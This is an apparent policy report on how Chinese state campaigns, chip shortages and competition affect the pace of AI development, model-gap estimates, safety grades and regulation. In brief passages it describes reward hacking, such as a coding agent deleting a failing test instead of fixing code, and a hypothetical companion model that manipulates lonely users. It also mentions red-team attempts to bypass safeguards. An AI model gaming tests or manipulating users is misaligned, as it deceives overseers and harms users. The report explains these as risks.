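DeepSeek did much of the preparation itself. It worked closely with Huawei to make sure V4 would run on Ascend chips, Fortune (2026) reported. Its technical report describes tests, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, of its method for dividing the model among many chips, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026). DeepSeek also wrote some of the lowest-level software in a language that engineers can translate for different chips, so they have less to rewrite when they switch.

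In August 2025, only months after the R2 failure, DeepSeek was preparing for better Chinese hardware. It trained V3.1 with a number format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Such work doesn't immediately benefit users, but it could save time with each later model.

Most of this progress is in inference. Huawei said its whole range of Ascend systems could run V4, but the South China Morning Post noted the leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training. ChinaTalk believes V4 did too. The capacity the state has helped build is therefore more useful for deploying models than for developing the next frontier model.

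There were too few chips even for deployment. When DeepSeek released V4, it warned that a shortage of advanced computing power limited how many requests the larger version could handle. It expected to cut prices sharply once Huawei shipped its newest systems in volume later in 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July, three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, so that customers could use their own machines.

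According to Chan, export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, but they have also pushed Chinese developers and chipmakers to work together and may speed up the chip industry in the long run. Chinese chipmakers aim to raise production of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. Their success depends largely on older lithography machines, because a commercial Chinese version of the most advanced kind is probably still years away.

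### How large is the gap in late 2026?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models three to seven months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ because researchers test different skills and count from different dates. Many estimates compare open-weight models, whose weights are published, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their models closed, so these figures may slightly overstate China's lag.

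| What the researchers compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Date of reaching the same overall score, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Combined score on many tests, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity skills, British government tests, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity skills, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
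| Public tests, after R1 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private tests, after R1 | 8 to 10 months |

The 93-day figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index that combines several tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

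This measure grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It was 52 days if counted from 23 October, when customers could first use the model through Moonshot's own service (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On a different index from the same testing company, Kimi scored higher at launch than all but one American model.

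The same arithmetic shows why Moonshot's warning matters. If a model starts two months behind and no Chinese developer improves on it for six months, the gap reaches eight months before the next release, or 14 months if the wait is 12. Other Chinese developers would probably release something better before then, but they also face the new American rule.

Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many tests into one scale and found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the longest task a model can handle, by the time a person would need to do it. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so a delay of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. When the best closed model can do a 12-hour job, the best open one can do a job of about seven hours.

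The gap is wider in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months.

Models may also look better on public tests than they are, because developers can train on the questions or on very similar ones. *How far behind are open models?* used nine public and eight private tests and found that open models were about four months further behind on the private ones. Catching up on popular tests is therefore weak evidence that Chinese models have caught up in general.

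Some estimates of the gap are higher still. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that open models have always been six to 18 months behind, though this is an expert's judgement, not a calculation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. None of these estimates includes unreleased models, so the true gap between laboratories could be larger or smaller.

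It is also unclear whether the gap is narrowing. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. The British institute also found a narrower gap than the six to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's average for the gap rose from three months to four. ChinaTalk predicted in April 2026 that Chinese models would fall further and further behind for lack of chips, but by November that had not clearly happened. That may change now that Washington has restricted overseas computing.

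### Can Beijing have faster models and Chinese chips?

Self-reliance and frontier progress may support each other over many years, but in the short term they compete for engineers' time. A developer that moves its training to an unfamiliar chip has less time to improve its next model. If the chip is unreliable, training runs can fail even when the state pushes for both goals.

From Beijing's point of view, Chinese chips are a kind of insurance against a complete American cut-off. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that its guidance delays each new model by four months and that a cut-off would set unprepared developers back 12 months. If Chinese chips could prevent that whole setback, the guidance would, on average, save more time than it lost when the chance of a cut-off was above one in three. If the chips could prevent only half the setback, because they run models well but train them badly,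 the chance would have to be above two in three. The policy's value therefore depends both on what Washington does and on how soon Chinese chips can handle training.

Beijing has also limited the damage by not insisting on domestic chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training after its attempt with Huawei's chips failed, and the guidance on data centres left room for exceptions. Strict enforcement would probably have slowed frontier models more. But it might also have forced Chinese chipmakers to fix the problems with training on their chips sooner, because Huawei faces less pressure when its customers can return to Nvidia.

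Because of the American rule of November 2026, Beijing's preference for Chinese chips now slows developers less. Advice to avoid foreign chips slows only developers that could otherwise use them, and there are now fewer of these. Future delays will therefore be harder to attribute to Beijing, even if its guidance stays the same.

AI Plus is less exposed to the drive for self-reliance than frontier developers are. A hospital or factory mostly needs chips that can run a finished model, which Chinese chips already do. It can also wait a few months for a better model without stopping its rollout. The harder test for self-reliance will be whether a leading Chinese developer can train a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips and release it on time.

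## How much of developers' haste comes from the state?

Zhipu released six versions of its GLM model in about 11 months, from GLM-4.6 in September 2025 to GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Its accounts suggest that programmers who pay for its models influenced this pace more than officials did. Chinese developers also compete with each other and with American companies while losing a lot of money, so most of them would probably be in a hurry even without AI Plus.

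### Competition among Chinese developers

The price war between Chinese developers began more than a year before the State Council published the AI Plus Opinions. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes how ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and how Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% price cut for V4-Pro. A developer whose rival cuts prices can either match the cut or release a model good enough to justify a higher price.

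Zhipu's average price for cloud access to its models roughly doubled between January and August 2026, while use grew more than 40-fold. Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports that MiniMax also raised its prices, because demand was strong and computing capacity was short. But The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* reports that rivals such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were still cutting prices and hurrying out new models in August. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax could therefore count on keeping its customers.

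New competitors can also appear quickly. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies that make competitive models, compared with a handful in the United States. The electronics company Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025. Within 12 months, they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose between models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and reached OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. It trained the model entirely on Chinese chips, which DeepSeek had failed to do with R2.

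Developers also poach each other's researchers. ByteDance and Tencent have offered millions to recruit them, and Lin notes that the leading Chinese developers are all within a two-hour flight of each other. A developer has less reason to hold back a model if a researcher could soon take an idea it uses to a rival.

Lin concludes that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as state direction does. But the two are hard to separate, because provinces fund rival AI champions, which keeps more developers competing. Anhui's AI plan lists competition between regions as a reason for the province's investments. Still, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent made some of the deepest price cuts, and these large private companies could have afforded them without provincial help.

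### Keeping up with American models

China's leadership wants to catch up with the United States, but developers have commercial reasons to want this too. Programmers can often choose between Zhipu's GLM and an American model, and Zhipu had customers in 218 countries and regions by early 2026. The *Interim Results Announcement* (2026) from Z.AI, the name Zhipu uses abroad, compares its model with Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on two tests of cybersecurity skills. The company reported that its model beat both on one test and came third on the other.

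Zhipu told shareholders that leading a ranking at one moment matters less than the ability to keep releasing better models faster and more cheaply. It supported this with a chart of 27 flagship models that five developers had released since September 2025. Zhipu's six releases were close to the average of 5.4 for the group it chose.

New training methods also make frequent releases possible. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, but Zhipu spent a month training it further on long tasks, and the share of coding jobs it finished in the company's own tests rose by over 50%. An agent built on GLM-5.3 then helped engineers write the software that runs a cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and halved the time they needed to develop some of its components. Better models would therefore have shortened Zhipu's development time even if the government had set no targets.

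### Losses and stock-market listings

Zhipu and MiniMax spend much more on research than they earn. The table uses Zhipu's results and MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement* (2026).

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan | $116.6 million |
| Growth in revenue over a year | 400% | 283% |
| Research and development | 2,131 million yuan | $296.9 million |
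| Research spending per unit of revenue | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Loss | 2,072 million yuan | $358.0 million |

MiniMax had $1.32 billion in cash at the end of June. Its adjusted loss, which leaves out items such as share-based pay, was $293 million for the half-year. If that loss roughly matches the cash it uses, the money would last a little over two years. MiniMax therefore has to increase its revenue or find more investors fairly soon.

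A new model can help with both. Zhipu says every sharp rise in its revenue came after its models improved and could do new kinds of work. Most of its customers now pay by use, and they can switch to a better model more easily than companies that run Zhipu's software on their own machines. Both companies' pre-listing prospectuses suggest a similar cycle. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* links the companies' continuing losses to fierce competition and rapid technical upgrades.

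The companies also named these pressures as risks. Zhipu warned investors that it could suffer if it failed to upgrade its technology in a constantly changing industry, and MiniMax said many of its competitors had more money, data and technical resources. Zhipu also listed stricter regulation as a risk, which makes the state a possible obstacle. Such warnings are weak evidence of what managers worry about, because companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

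Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026. They now publish results every six months, and investors can compare them directly. Zhipu plans to raise another 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) in Shanghai, mainly to develop models, and MiniMax is considering a listing there too. A company has a reason to show investors a new model before asking them for money. This is a plausible motive for haste, but it is not evidence that either company moved a release date.

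The state may add to this pressure by funding other industries. When Zhipu went public, the commentator Robyn Mak noted that government money was going to "hard tech" such as semiconductors and aerospace. A model developer that gets little of it has to impress private investors instead. Zhipu is a partial exception because its shareholders include several local state funds.

### How much do they depend on government customers?

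Government customers probably provide only a small share of Zhipu's revenue now, although their share was much larger in 2025. Public bodies usually prefer "on-premise" models, which run on the customer's own machines and keep its data there. These brought in 84.8% of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, telecommunications companies, most of them state-owned, provided 13.6% of on-premise revenue, and other public-sector customers provided 29.4%. Together, these customers provided 43% of on-premise revenue, or about 36% of all revenue.

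A year later, on-premise sales were down to 13.5% of revenue. If the mix of customers stayed the same, the public sector's share of total revenue fell to about 6%. Even if every on-premise customer were a public body, the share would be only 13.5%, though some public bodies may also buy through the cloud. Zhipu says demand from large enterprises and public institutions now plays a supplementary role in its revenue.

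Zhipu's total revenue rose by 763 million yuan over the year. Its cloud revenue rose by 796 million, which accounts for all of the growth and made up for a fall in on-premise sales. Much of the new demand came from coding tools and agents. In March 2026, while city districts were still drafting their OpenClaw subsidies, Zhipu launched a subscription for people who wanted to run such agents. It had 100,000 subscribers within two days and 400,000 within 20, according to the *Annual Results Announcement* (2026) of Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu's formal name at the time.

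Public customers may have mattered more when Zhipu was smaller. But in 2025, its on-premise sales to public and private customers combined came to 534 million yuan, about a sixth of the 3.18 billion it spent on research. Investors, including the state funds, paid for most of the rest. The state has therefore probably influenced Zhipu's speed more through investment than through purchases.

MiniMax depends even less on the Chinese government. It earned 60.8% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, and ChinaTalk found that it had sought less government money than Zhipu. Its largest product in 2025 was a companion app for chatting with AI characters. But its mainland revenue grew more than fivefold in a year, while its revenue elsewhere roughly tripled. AI Plus may have contributed to that mainland growth, but MiniMax's figures do not show how much of it came from public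 bodies or subsidised companies.

### DeepSeek's speed before and after it became famous

DeepSeek's history suggests that a Chinese developer does not need early state backing to move fast. The company grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping in the weeks after it released R1, the model that made it famous (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*).

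DeepSeek's next flagship after those meetings was late, partly because officials advised the company to use Huawei's chips. This is only one company, and the delay had other causes too, but it suggests that state attention does not reliably speed up a frontier developer. This case can't be used to tell how fast DeepSeek would have been if officials had left it alone.

DeepSeek was also unusual in having a hedge fund to pay its early costs. A start-up without a rich parent company might have needed a city's investment to release anything. Zhipu, which had state investors, also released models quickly. Since the two companies were funded so differently, competition and better training methods are more likely than state backing to explain their speed.

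### Does the haste show in safety work?

The best comparison of developers' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which an independent panel graded nine American, Chinese and European companies in July 2026. The three that failed were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one".

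The table compares the result with the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that edition's full ranking.

| Company | Country | Place among eight, December 2025 | Place among nine, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Top three | 1st (C+) |
| OpenAI | United States | Top three | 2nd (C) |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | Top three | 3rd (C) |
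| Meta | United States | 6th | 4th |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 5th | 5th or 6th |
| Alibaba | China | 8th | 5th or 6th |
| xAI | United States | 4th | 7th (F) |
| DeepSeek | China | 7th | 8th or 9th (F) |
| Mistral | France | Not rated | 8th or 9th (F) |

Alibaba rose from last place while DeepSeek's grade fell from the D range to an F. Both companies work under AI Plus, so the campaign alone cannot explain why they moved in opposite directions. xAI, which is under no such campaign, fell three places. The three highest grades all went to companies outside China. This is consistent with Chinese pressure weakening safety work, but those companies are also richer and have published safety policies for longer.

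The grades cover companies' disclosure and governance as well as their testing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify any particular model's safety. For the December edition, the reviewers used public documents and survey answers from five of the eight companies. A developer that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing could therefore get a poor grade. That month, the institute mainly criticized the lower-ranked companies for gaps in what they disclosed about risk assessments, incomplete safety frameworks and weak governance, such as a lack of whistleblowing policies.

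Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges made in Seoul in 2024. More than a dozen Chinese companies made their own safety commitments around the turn of 2025. By December 2025, Zhipu had also told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a plan for risks to humanity's survival. None of these promises shows how long a company tests a model or what result would make it delay a release.

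Zhipu has described its testing in more detail than that. It says that before releasing a model for download, it works with Chinese security teams that try to make the model misbehave, and it runs automated attempts to get around the model's safeguards. It says it also invites outside specialists to assess dangerous abilities and gives only verified researchers access to the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. But Zhipu does not give the length of the tests, their results or a standard for passing.

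Zhipu reports 2,436 vulnerabilities found since the launch of GLM-5.2, in other people's software such as browsers and operating systems. This shows that the model is good at finding weaknesses, which makes it useful to defenders and potentially dangerous in the hands of attackers. The figure is easy to mistake for a safety result, but it doesn't measure whether the model follows its instructions.

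Zhipu also tested GLM-5.3-Flash on the public before its official release, offering it on two platforms under the name Ox-Alpha without saying who had made it. Users ran more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days. A trial of this size can reveal faults that a small team would miss, but it also exposes users to those faults before the developer has finished looking for them. The results Zhipu reported from the trial were about the model's popularity.

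Some safety work helps a developer commercially, so competition does not always reduce it. When Zhipu trains a model on long tasks, it looks for "reward shortcuts", ways for the model to earn credit without doing the job, such as a coding agent deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program. This misalignment also makes the product worse, so Zhipu would want to prevent it even if no regulator or safety reviewer asked. Developers have less commercial reason to look for behaviour that customers rarely notice.

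### American developers are in a hurry too

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds, according to reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These companies have no AI Plus targets to meet, so competition can evidently weaken safety commitments without a state campaign like China's.

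But American companies are an imperfect comparison group, because they face a different kind of political pressure. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that US officials and companies use the race with China as a reason to avoid regulation. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, but it did not become law. Some of the American haste may therefore be a response to China, including Chinese policy.

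This makes it harder to measure the effect of Chinese policy. Suppose AI Plus led Chinese developers to cut their testing by a week, and American developers then did the same to keep up. A researcher comparing the two countries would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the campaign had no effect.

### Other reasons why testing might be weak

If a Chinese developer tests too little, state pressure is only one possible cause. The developer could also lack staff or computing power, or face few legal requirements to test.

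| Possible cause | What it would predict | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Small staff | Larger companies test more | Mixed: Alibaba was last in December 2025 but passed DeepSeek by July |
| Scarce computing power | Developers with more chips test more | Mixed: the top three have far more chips, but xAI and Mistral failed without China's chip restrictions |
| Weak legal demand | Testing improves when a law requires it | Plausible, but Mistral failed although the EU has an AI law |
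| State pressure to hurry | Tests shrink before official deadlines, most of all at developers with close state ties | Zhipu has closer state ties than DeepSeek but a better grade |

MiniMax had 568 full-time employees at the end of June 2026, including management and sales. A company of that size may have only a few people to spare for safety tests, and may need them to finish the next model. Hiring more testers would help if a shortage of staff were the problem, but it would make little difference if managers ignored their findings.

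A shortage of computing power is a weaker explanation for skipping tests altogether. Zhipu said demand for its models had exceeded its computing capacity since February 2026, so any chip it uses for testing can't serve paying customers. But most tests only run a finished model, which takes far less computing power than training one. A shortage could mean fewer long tests with agents without preventing basic ones.

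Weak legal requirements fit the evidence somewhat better. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that the association mainly represented China abroad and did not itself test frontier models. Some of its members do test models, including for whether they would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of that work is sometimes unclear. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require reviews of services offered to the public, but as of June 2025 the association imposed no binding safety requirements on frontier developers.

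Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, also blames companies' poor safety grades on a lack of regulation, Fortune reported. Tegmark campaigns for regulation, so both the grades and this explanation come from its advocates.

Even under this explanation, the Chinese state may be partly responsible. Singer and colleagues write that the leadership's immediate priority has been AI innovation for economic growth. If officials avoid requiring tests because they want developers to stay competitive, they contribute to haste even without setting deadlines. A developer would then skip a slow test because a rival was about to release a model and no rule required the test.

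### What evidence could settle it?

Developers' internal schedules would be the best evidence of whether the state is causing haste. If a developer cut planned safety tests from three weeks to one after a ministry asked to show the model at a conference, the dated plan and the ministry's message would directly link state pressure to the cut. If the cut came the day after a rival's launch instead, competition would be the better explanation. Interviews with testers could also help, especially if people at several companies independently described similar requests.

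Release dates are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. Suppose a developer releases six models in 48 weeks, during which there are four important political events. If researchers count the two weeks before each event as suspicious, those periods cover eight weeks, or a sixth of the time. Even if the developer chose its release dates at random, there would be about a 67% chance that at least one fell in a suspicious period. Researchers would need many releases from many developers, and would have to check whether rivals or investors better explained the timing.

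They would also need to know when each developer had originally planned to release its model. A model launched just before a party meeting could have been rushed to please officials or delayed by technical problems. Zhipu's delayed GLM-5.5, for example, might come out near a political event by coincidence.

The evidence described here includes no test schedules, interviews with testers or systematic studies of release dates, so it is unknown whether state pressure has shortened safety testing at any Chinese developer. The evidence of rushed testing is stronger for the hospitals that installed DeepSeek, but those hospitals, as customers, decided how long to test.

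## When has the state slowed AI down, and for what reasons?

Chinese regulators kept chatbots from the general public for months in 2023. In 2026, new rules led three of the country's largest technology companies to withdraw AI features that people were already using. Officials have also restricted foreign travel by leading AI researchers and foreign investment in AI companies. Their reasons include controlling what people read, saving money, keeping technology out of foreign hands, and protecting users and workers.

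### Control of information

Between 2020 and late 2022, Chinese officials cracked down on the country's biggest technology companies. They halted the payments company Ant Group's stock-market listing shortly before it was due, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi right after it listed in the United States. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie Endowment analysts who proposed the theory of cycles, link the crackdown to a wider push for party control under Xi.

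Those cases had little to do with AI itself, but the CAC also wrote its first AI rules in this period, covering recommendation algorithms from March 2022 and deepfakes from January 2023. The party worried that personalised news feeds could push aside the stories officials wanted people to see first. The rules led platforms to let users switch recommendations off, but some provisions were too vague to enforce, such as an instruction to "actively transmit positive energy". The CAC also required companies to file information about their algorithms in a new registry.

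It is hard to tell how much the crackdown slowed AI. A company can add an off switch to its news feed without delaying its next model. Fines and cancelled stock listings may have left less money for research, but Chinese companies still dominated the world market for facial recognition in these years.

The CAC's draft rules on generative AI, published in April 2023, were a more direct obstacle. They would have required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and all their models' answers. Nobody could have met this standard, because one false sentence among a billion in the training data would have broken the rule. Chinese scholars proposed changes at round tables and in articles, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version in July included many of the scholars' suggestions.

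Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023, but for at least four months it had no settled rules to follow for a full public launch. Baidu may have used some of that time to improve the product, but the CAC's control over public release makes this the best-documented regulatory delay to Chinese chatbots.

The CAC accepted filings for 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The monthly pace rose less than these totals suggest, because the final rules came out only in July 2023. If the CAC accepted all 64 in the last five months of 2023, it accepted about 13 a month, compared with about 20 in 2024. *Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig 2026) gives a cumulative total of 748 by the end of 2025, which would mean about 37 a month that year, but this figure comes from a text written by ChatGPT.

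The number of filings may have grown because more companies applied, even if each waited just as long. Some products still arrived late. Apple introduced Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024. In July 2026, 21 months later, Shanghai announced that the service had completed its filing, according to Yicai. Part of the gap may reflect Apple's own preparations for the Chinese market.

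Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may also have become less afraid of chatbots. A chatbot gives each answer to one person, so an occasional forbidden answer threatens the party's control of information less than a social media post about Taiwan that can reach millions.

### Warnings against waste

In July 2025, about six weeks before the State Council published the AI Plus Opinions, Xi Jinping asked at a meeting on urban development whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. He complained that new projects always involved these same few industries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025).

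The NDRC repeated the warning the week the Opinions came out. Zhang Kailin, an NDRC official, said the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" and wanted provinces to build on their own strengths. Fortune interpreted this as an attempt to calibrate AI development without slowing it overall. Shares in the chipmaker Cambricon fell by as much as 11% that day, but the company had just warned investors about how fast its share price had risen, so Zhang's remarks may not have caused the drop.

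In January 2026, Xi told officials at the Central Party School that AI was "epoch-making" and called for faster progress in Chinese technology. In the same speech, he warned them not to rush in blindly or abandon old industries for new ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech*. A provincial leader could therefore have cited the speech to justify either building or cancelling a data centre.

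These warnings did not visibly slow data-centre construction. Some local governments may have dropped projects, but national computing capacity still nearly tripled in the year or so after Xi's question. If the warnings had worked, they might have sped up AI development by leaving more chips for the big cloud companies.

In their October 2026 Opinions on new quality productive forces, the Central Committee and State Council threatened to hold officials strictly accountable for major losses caused by rushing into the same projects or investing blindly. They also banned officials from misusing policies in the name of new quality productive forces. But they did not define a major loss, and in the same document they told officials to implement AI Plus fully.

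Suppose a mayor opens a data centre this year and expects a promotion in year three, but the centre's losses become obvious only after four years. The threat of being held responsible matters only if superiors are willing to trace the losses back to an official who has since been promoted. Because the threat is mainly about financial losses, it also gives the mayor a reason to check whether the data centre will have customers, but little reason to check whether the agents running there follow their instructions.

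### Keeping people and technology in China

Beijing advised AI executives in March 2025 not to travel to the United States because it feared leaks, theft of technology and poaching. By May 2026, private-sector employees working on strategically important AI projects needed official permission to go abroad, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. The original report, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), relied on unnamed sources and gave Alibaba and DeepSeek as examples of the companies affected.

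Wider exit rules took effect on 15 September 2026. They let officials stop people from leaving China on suspicion of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) says the ban covers citizens whom officials consider a potential threat to national technology security. Two weeks later, the Russian trade site SecurityLab reported that the travel restrictions on AI specialists had been extended to their families.

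Officials have restricted foreign money too. In late 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that makes AI agents, for $2 billion. Manus had registered in Singapore, but the NDRC blocked the deal in April 2026. *The Manus Decision* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, calls this the first publicly confirmed case of China using its security review of foreign investment to undo a cross-border AI deal.

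That month, the NDRC and other agencies reportedly told several private companies to reject American capital unless they had explicit approval. The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money* names Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance among them. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported that Moonshot was considering a stock-market listing at the time. In May, an NDRC spokesperson said the government had never required technology companies to refuse foreign investment, but that such investment must not harm national security, according to The Standard's *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment NDRC says*. Both accounts could be true if officials gave informal advice that companies felt unable to ignore.

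None of these restrictions is known to have changed a release date. They could slow a developer down by reducing its funding or keeping its researchers from learning at conferences, but they could also speed up Chinese AI by preventing researchers from taking jobs abroad. Zhejiang's authorities told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek, although the company still lost staff to Chinese rivals.

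The travel limits could make work on misalignment harder. Much of the contact between Chinese and foreign safety researchers has taken place at international meetings. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) gives the example of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, where Zhipu's chief executive and senior scientists signed a statement on lines that AI development should not cross. Researchers who need permission to travel can still attend meetings in Beijing, but may find it harder to attend those in London or San Francisco.

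### Harm to users

The government adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025. They took effect on 1 September, which gave companies more than five months to prepare, and a national standard with the technical details came into force the same day. Companies must add a visible notice to the content and a hidden label to the file's data. The labels help people recognise AI-generated content, though they don't show whether it is accurate. The rules created extra work, but there is no clear case of a company delaying a model because of them.

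Rules on AI companions had a much larger effect. In late December 2025, the CAC published a draft covering services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. If a user clearly mentioned self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation. Companies would also need each user's separate consent to train models on their conversations, whereas existing standards let them do so unless the user opted out. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) says the consent requirement would be a major blow because almost all the companies train on such data, and expects the CAC to soften or remove it.

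Five agencies, including the NDRC and MIIT, published the final rules for AI companions on 10 April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China introduces rules for AI companion*. Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* describes their scope as much narrower than the draft's. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) explains that they apply only to "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, work, education and scientific research. Companies must remind users to take a break after two hours, respond to signs of dependency and intervene in a crisis. The rules also ban AI romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026).

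Three companies had withdrawn features by 15 July, when the rules took effect. Tencent removed custom agents from its Yuanbao assistant in June. Alibaba's Qwen disabled humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July, and ByteDance's Doubao took its agent feature offline five days later. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that users protested because they would lose their chat histories. Doubao told users only that it was adjusting product functions, but given the timing, the rules were almost certainly the main reason.

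The companies seem to have withdrawn more than they had to. Users of Doubao and Qwen could build romantic characters, but also tutors and work assistants, which the rules don't cover. Removing the whole feature may have been easier than checking which of the users' creations had become emotional companions. A narrow rule can therefore hold back a wider range of products than regulators intended.

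These rules partly address misalignment. Suppose a developer trains an AI companion to give answers that users like, and it learns to make lonely people feel guilty about logging off. If nobody at the company wanted this, the companion is misaligned, and a rule against encouraging dependency could force the company to find the problem. If managers designed the companion to keep people talking, the rule may still protect users, but the harm comes from a business decision rather than misalignment.

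The quickest shutdown came during China's 2025 university entrance exam, when companies had to turn off AI functions nationwide for four days to prevent cheating, according to Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*. The delay was tiny, but the episode suggests that officials could get major companies to switch off a feature within days if they knew it was dangerous.

### What must a model pass before release?

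China requires checks before a chatbot's public launch. TC260, a standards body linked to the CAC, explained in detail how companies should test training data and answers for illegal content. Teams from the CAC also check how often a model responds acceptably to politically sensitive questions. Failing these checks can delay a release until the company fixes its model.

But a model can pass such a test and still be misaligned. It might refuse all 1,000 sensitive questions, then delete the wrong folder when a user asks it to tidy a computer. Testers would find the second problem only if they gave the model files and watched what it did with them. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* notes that the earlier rules focused on content, algorithms and data, and offered little guidance on agents or ethics.

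Chinese officials have gradually widened their view of the risks. In July 2024, the party's leadership called for systems to oversee AI safety, in a passage that also covered disasters, food, drugs and biosafety. Sheehan concluded from this that the leaders meant large-scale threats to public safety, not just forbidden content. TC260 has since gathered experts to consider whether models could help terrorists or allow novices to make biological weapons, according to Singer. A May 2026 government document on AI agents also lists loss of control as a danger, according to Cowhig's post.

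Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must now set up ethics committees and carry out reviews. Some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs an expert review, according to Latham & Watkins. An expert review could delay a release over concerns more closely related to misalignment than political content is, but only if the experts tested how the system behaved and had the power to stop it.

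The CAC's existing checks would make a stronger requirement easier to introduce. Regulators already decide which public services may launch, so they could add tests of whether an agent stays within its permissions and stops when told. They would still need a separate way to cover agents that companies use only internally.

### The missing AI law

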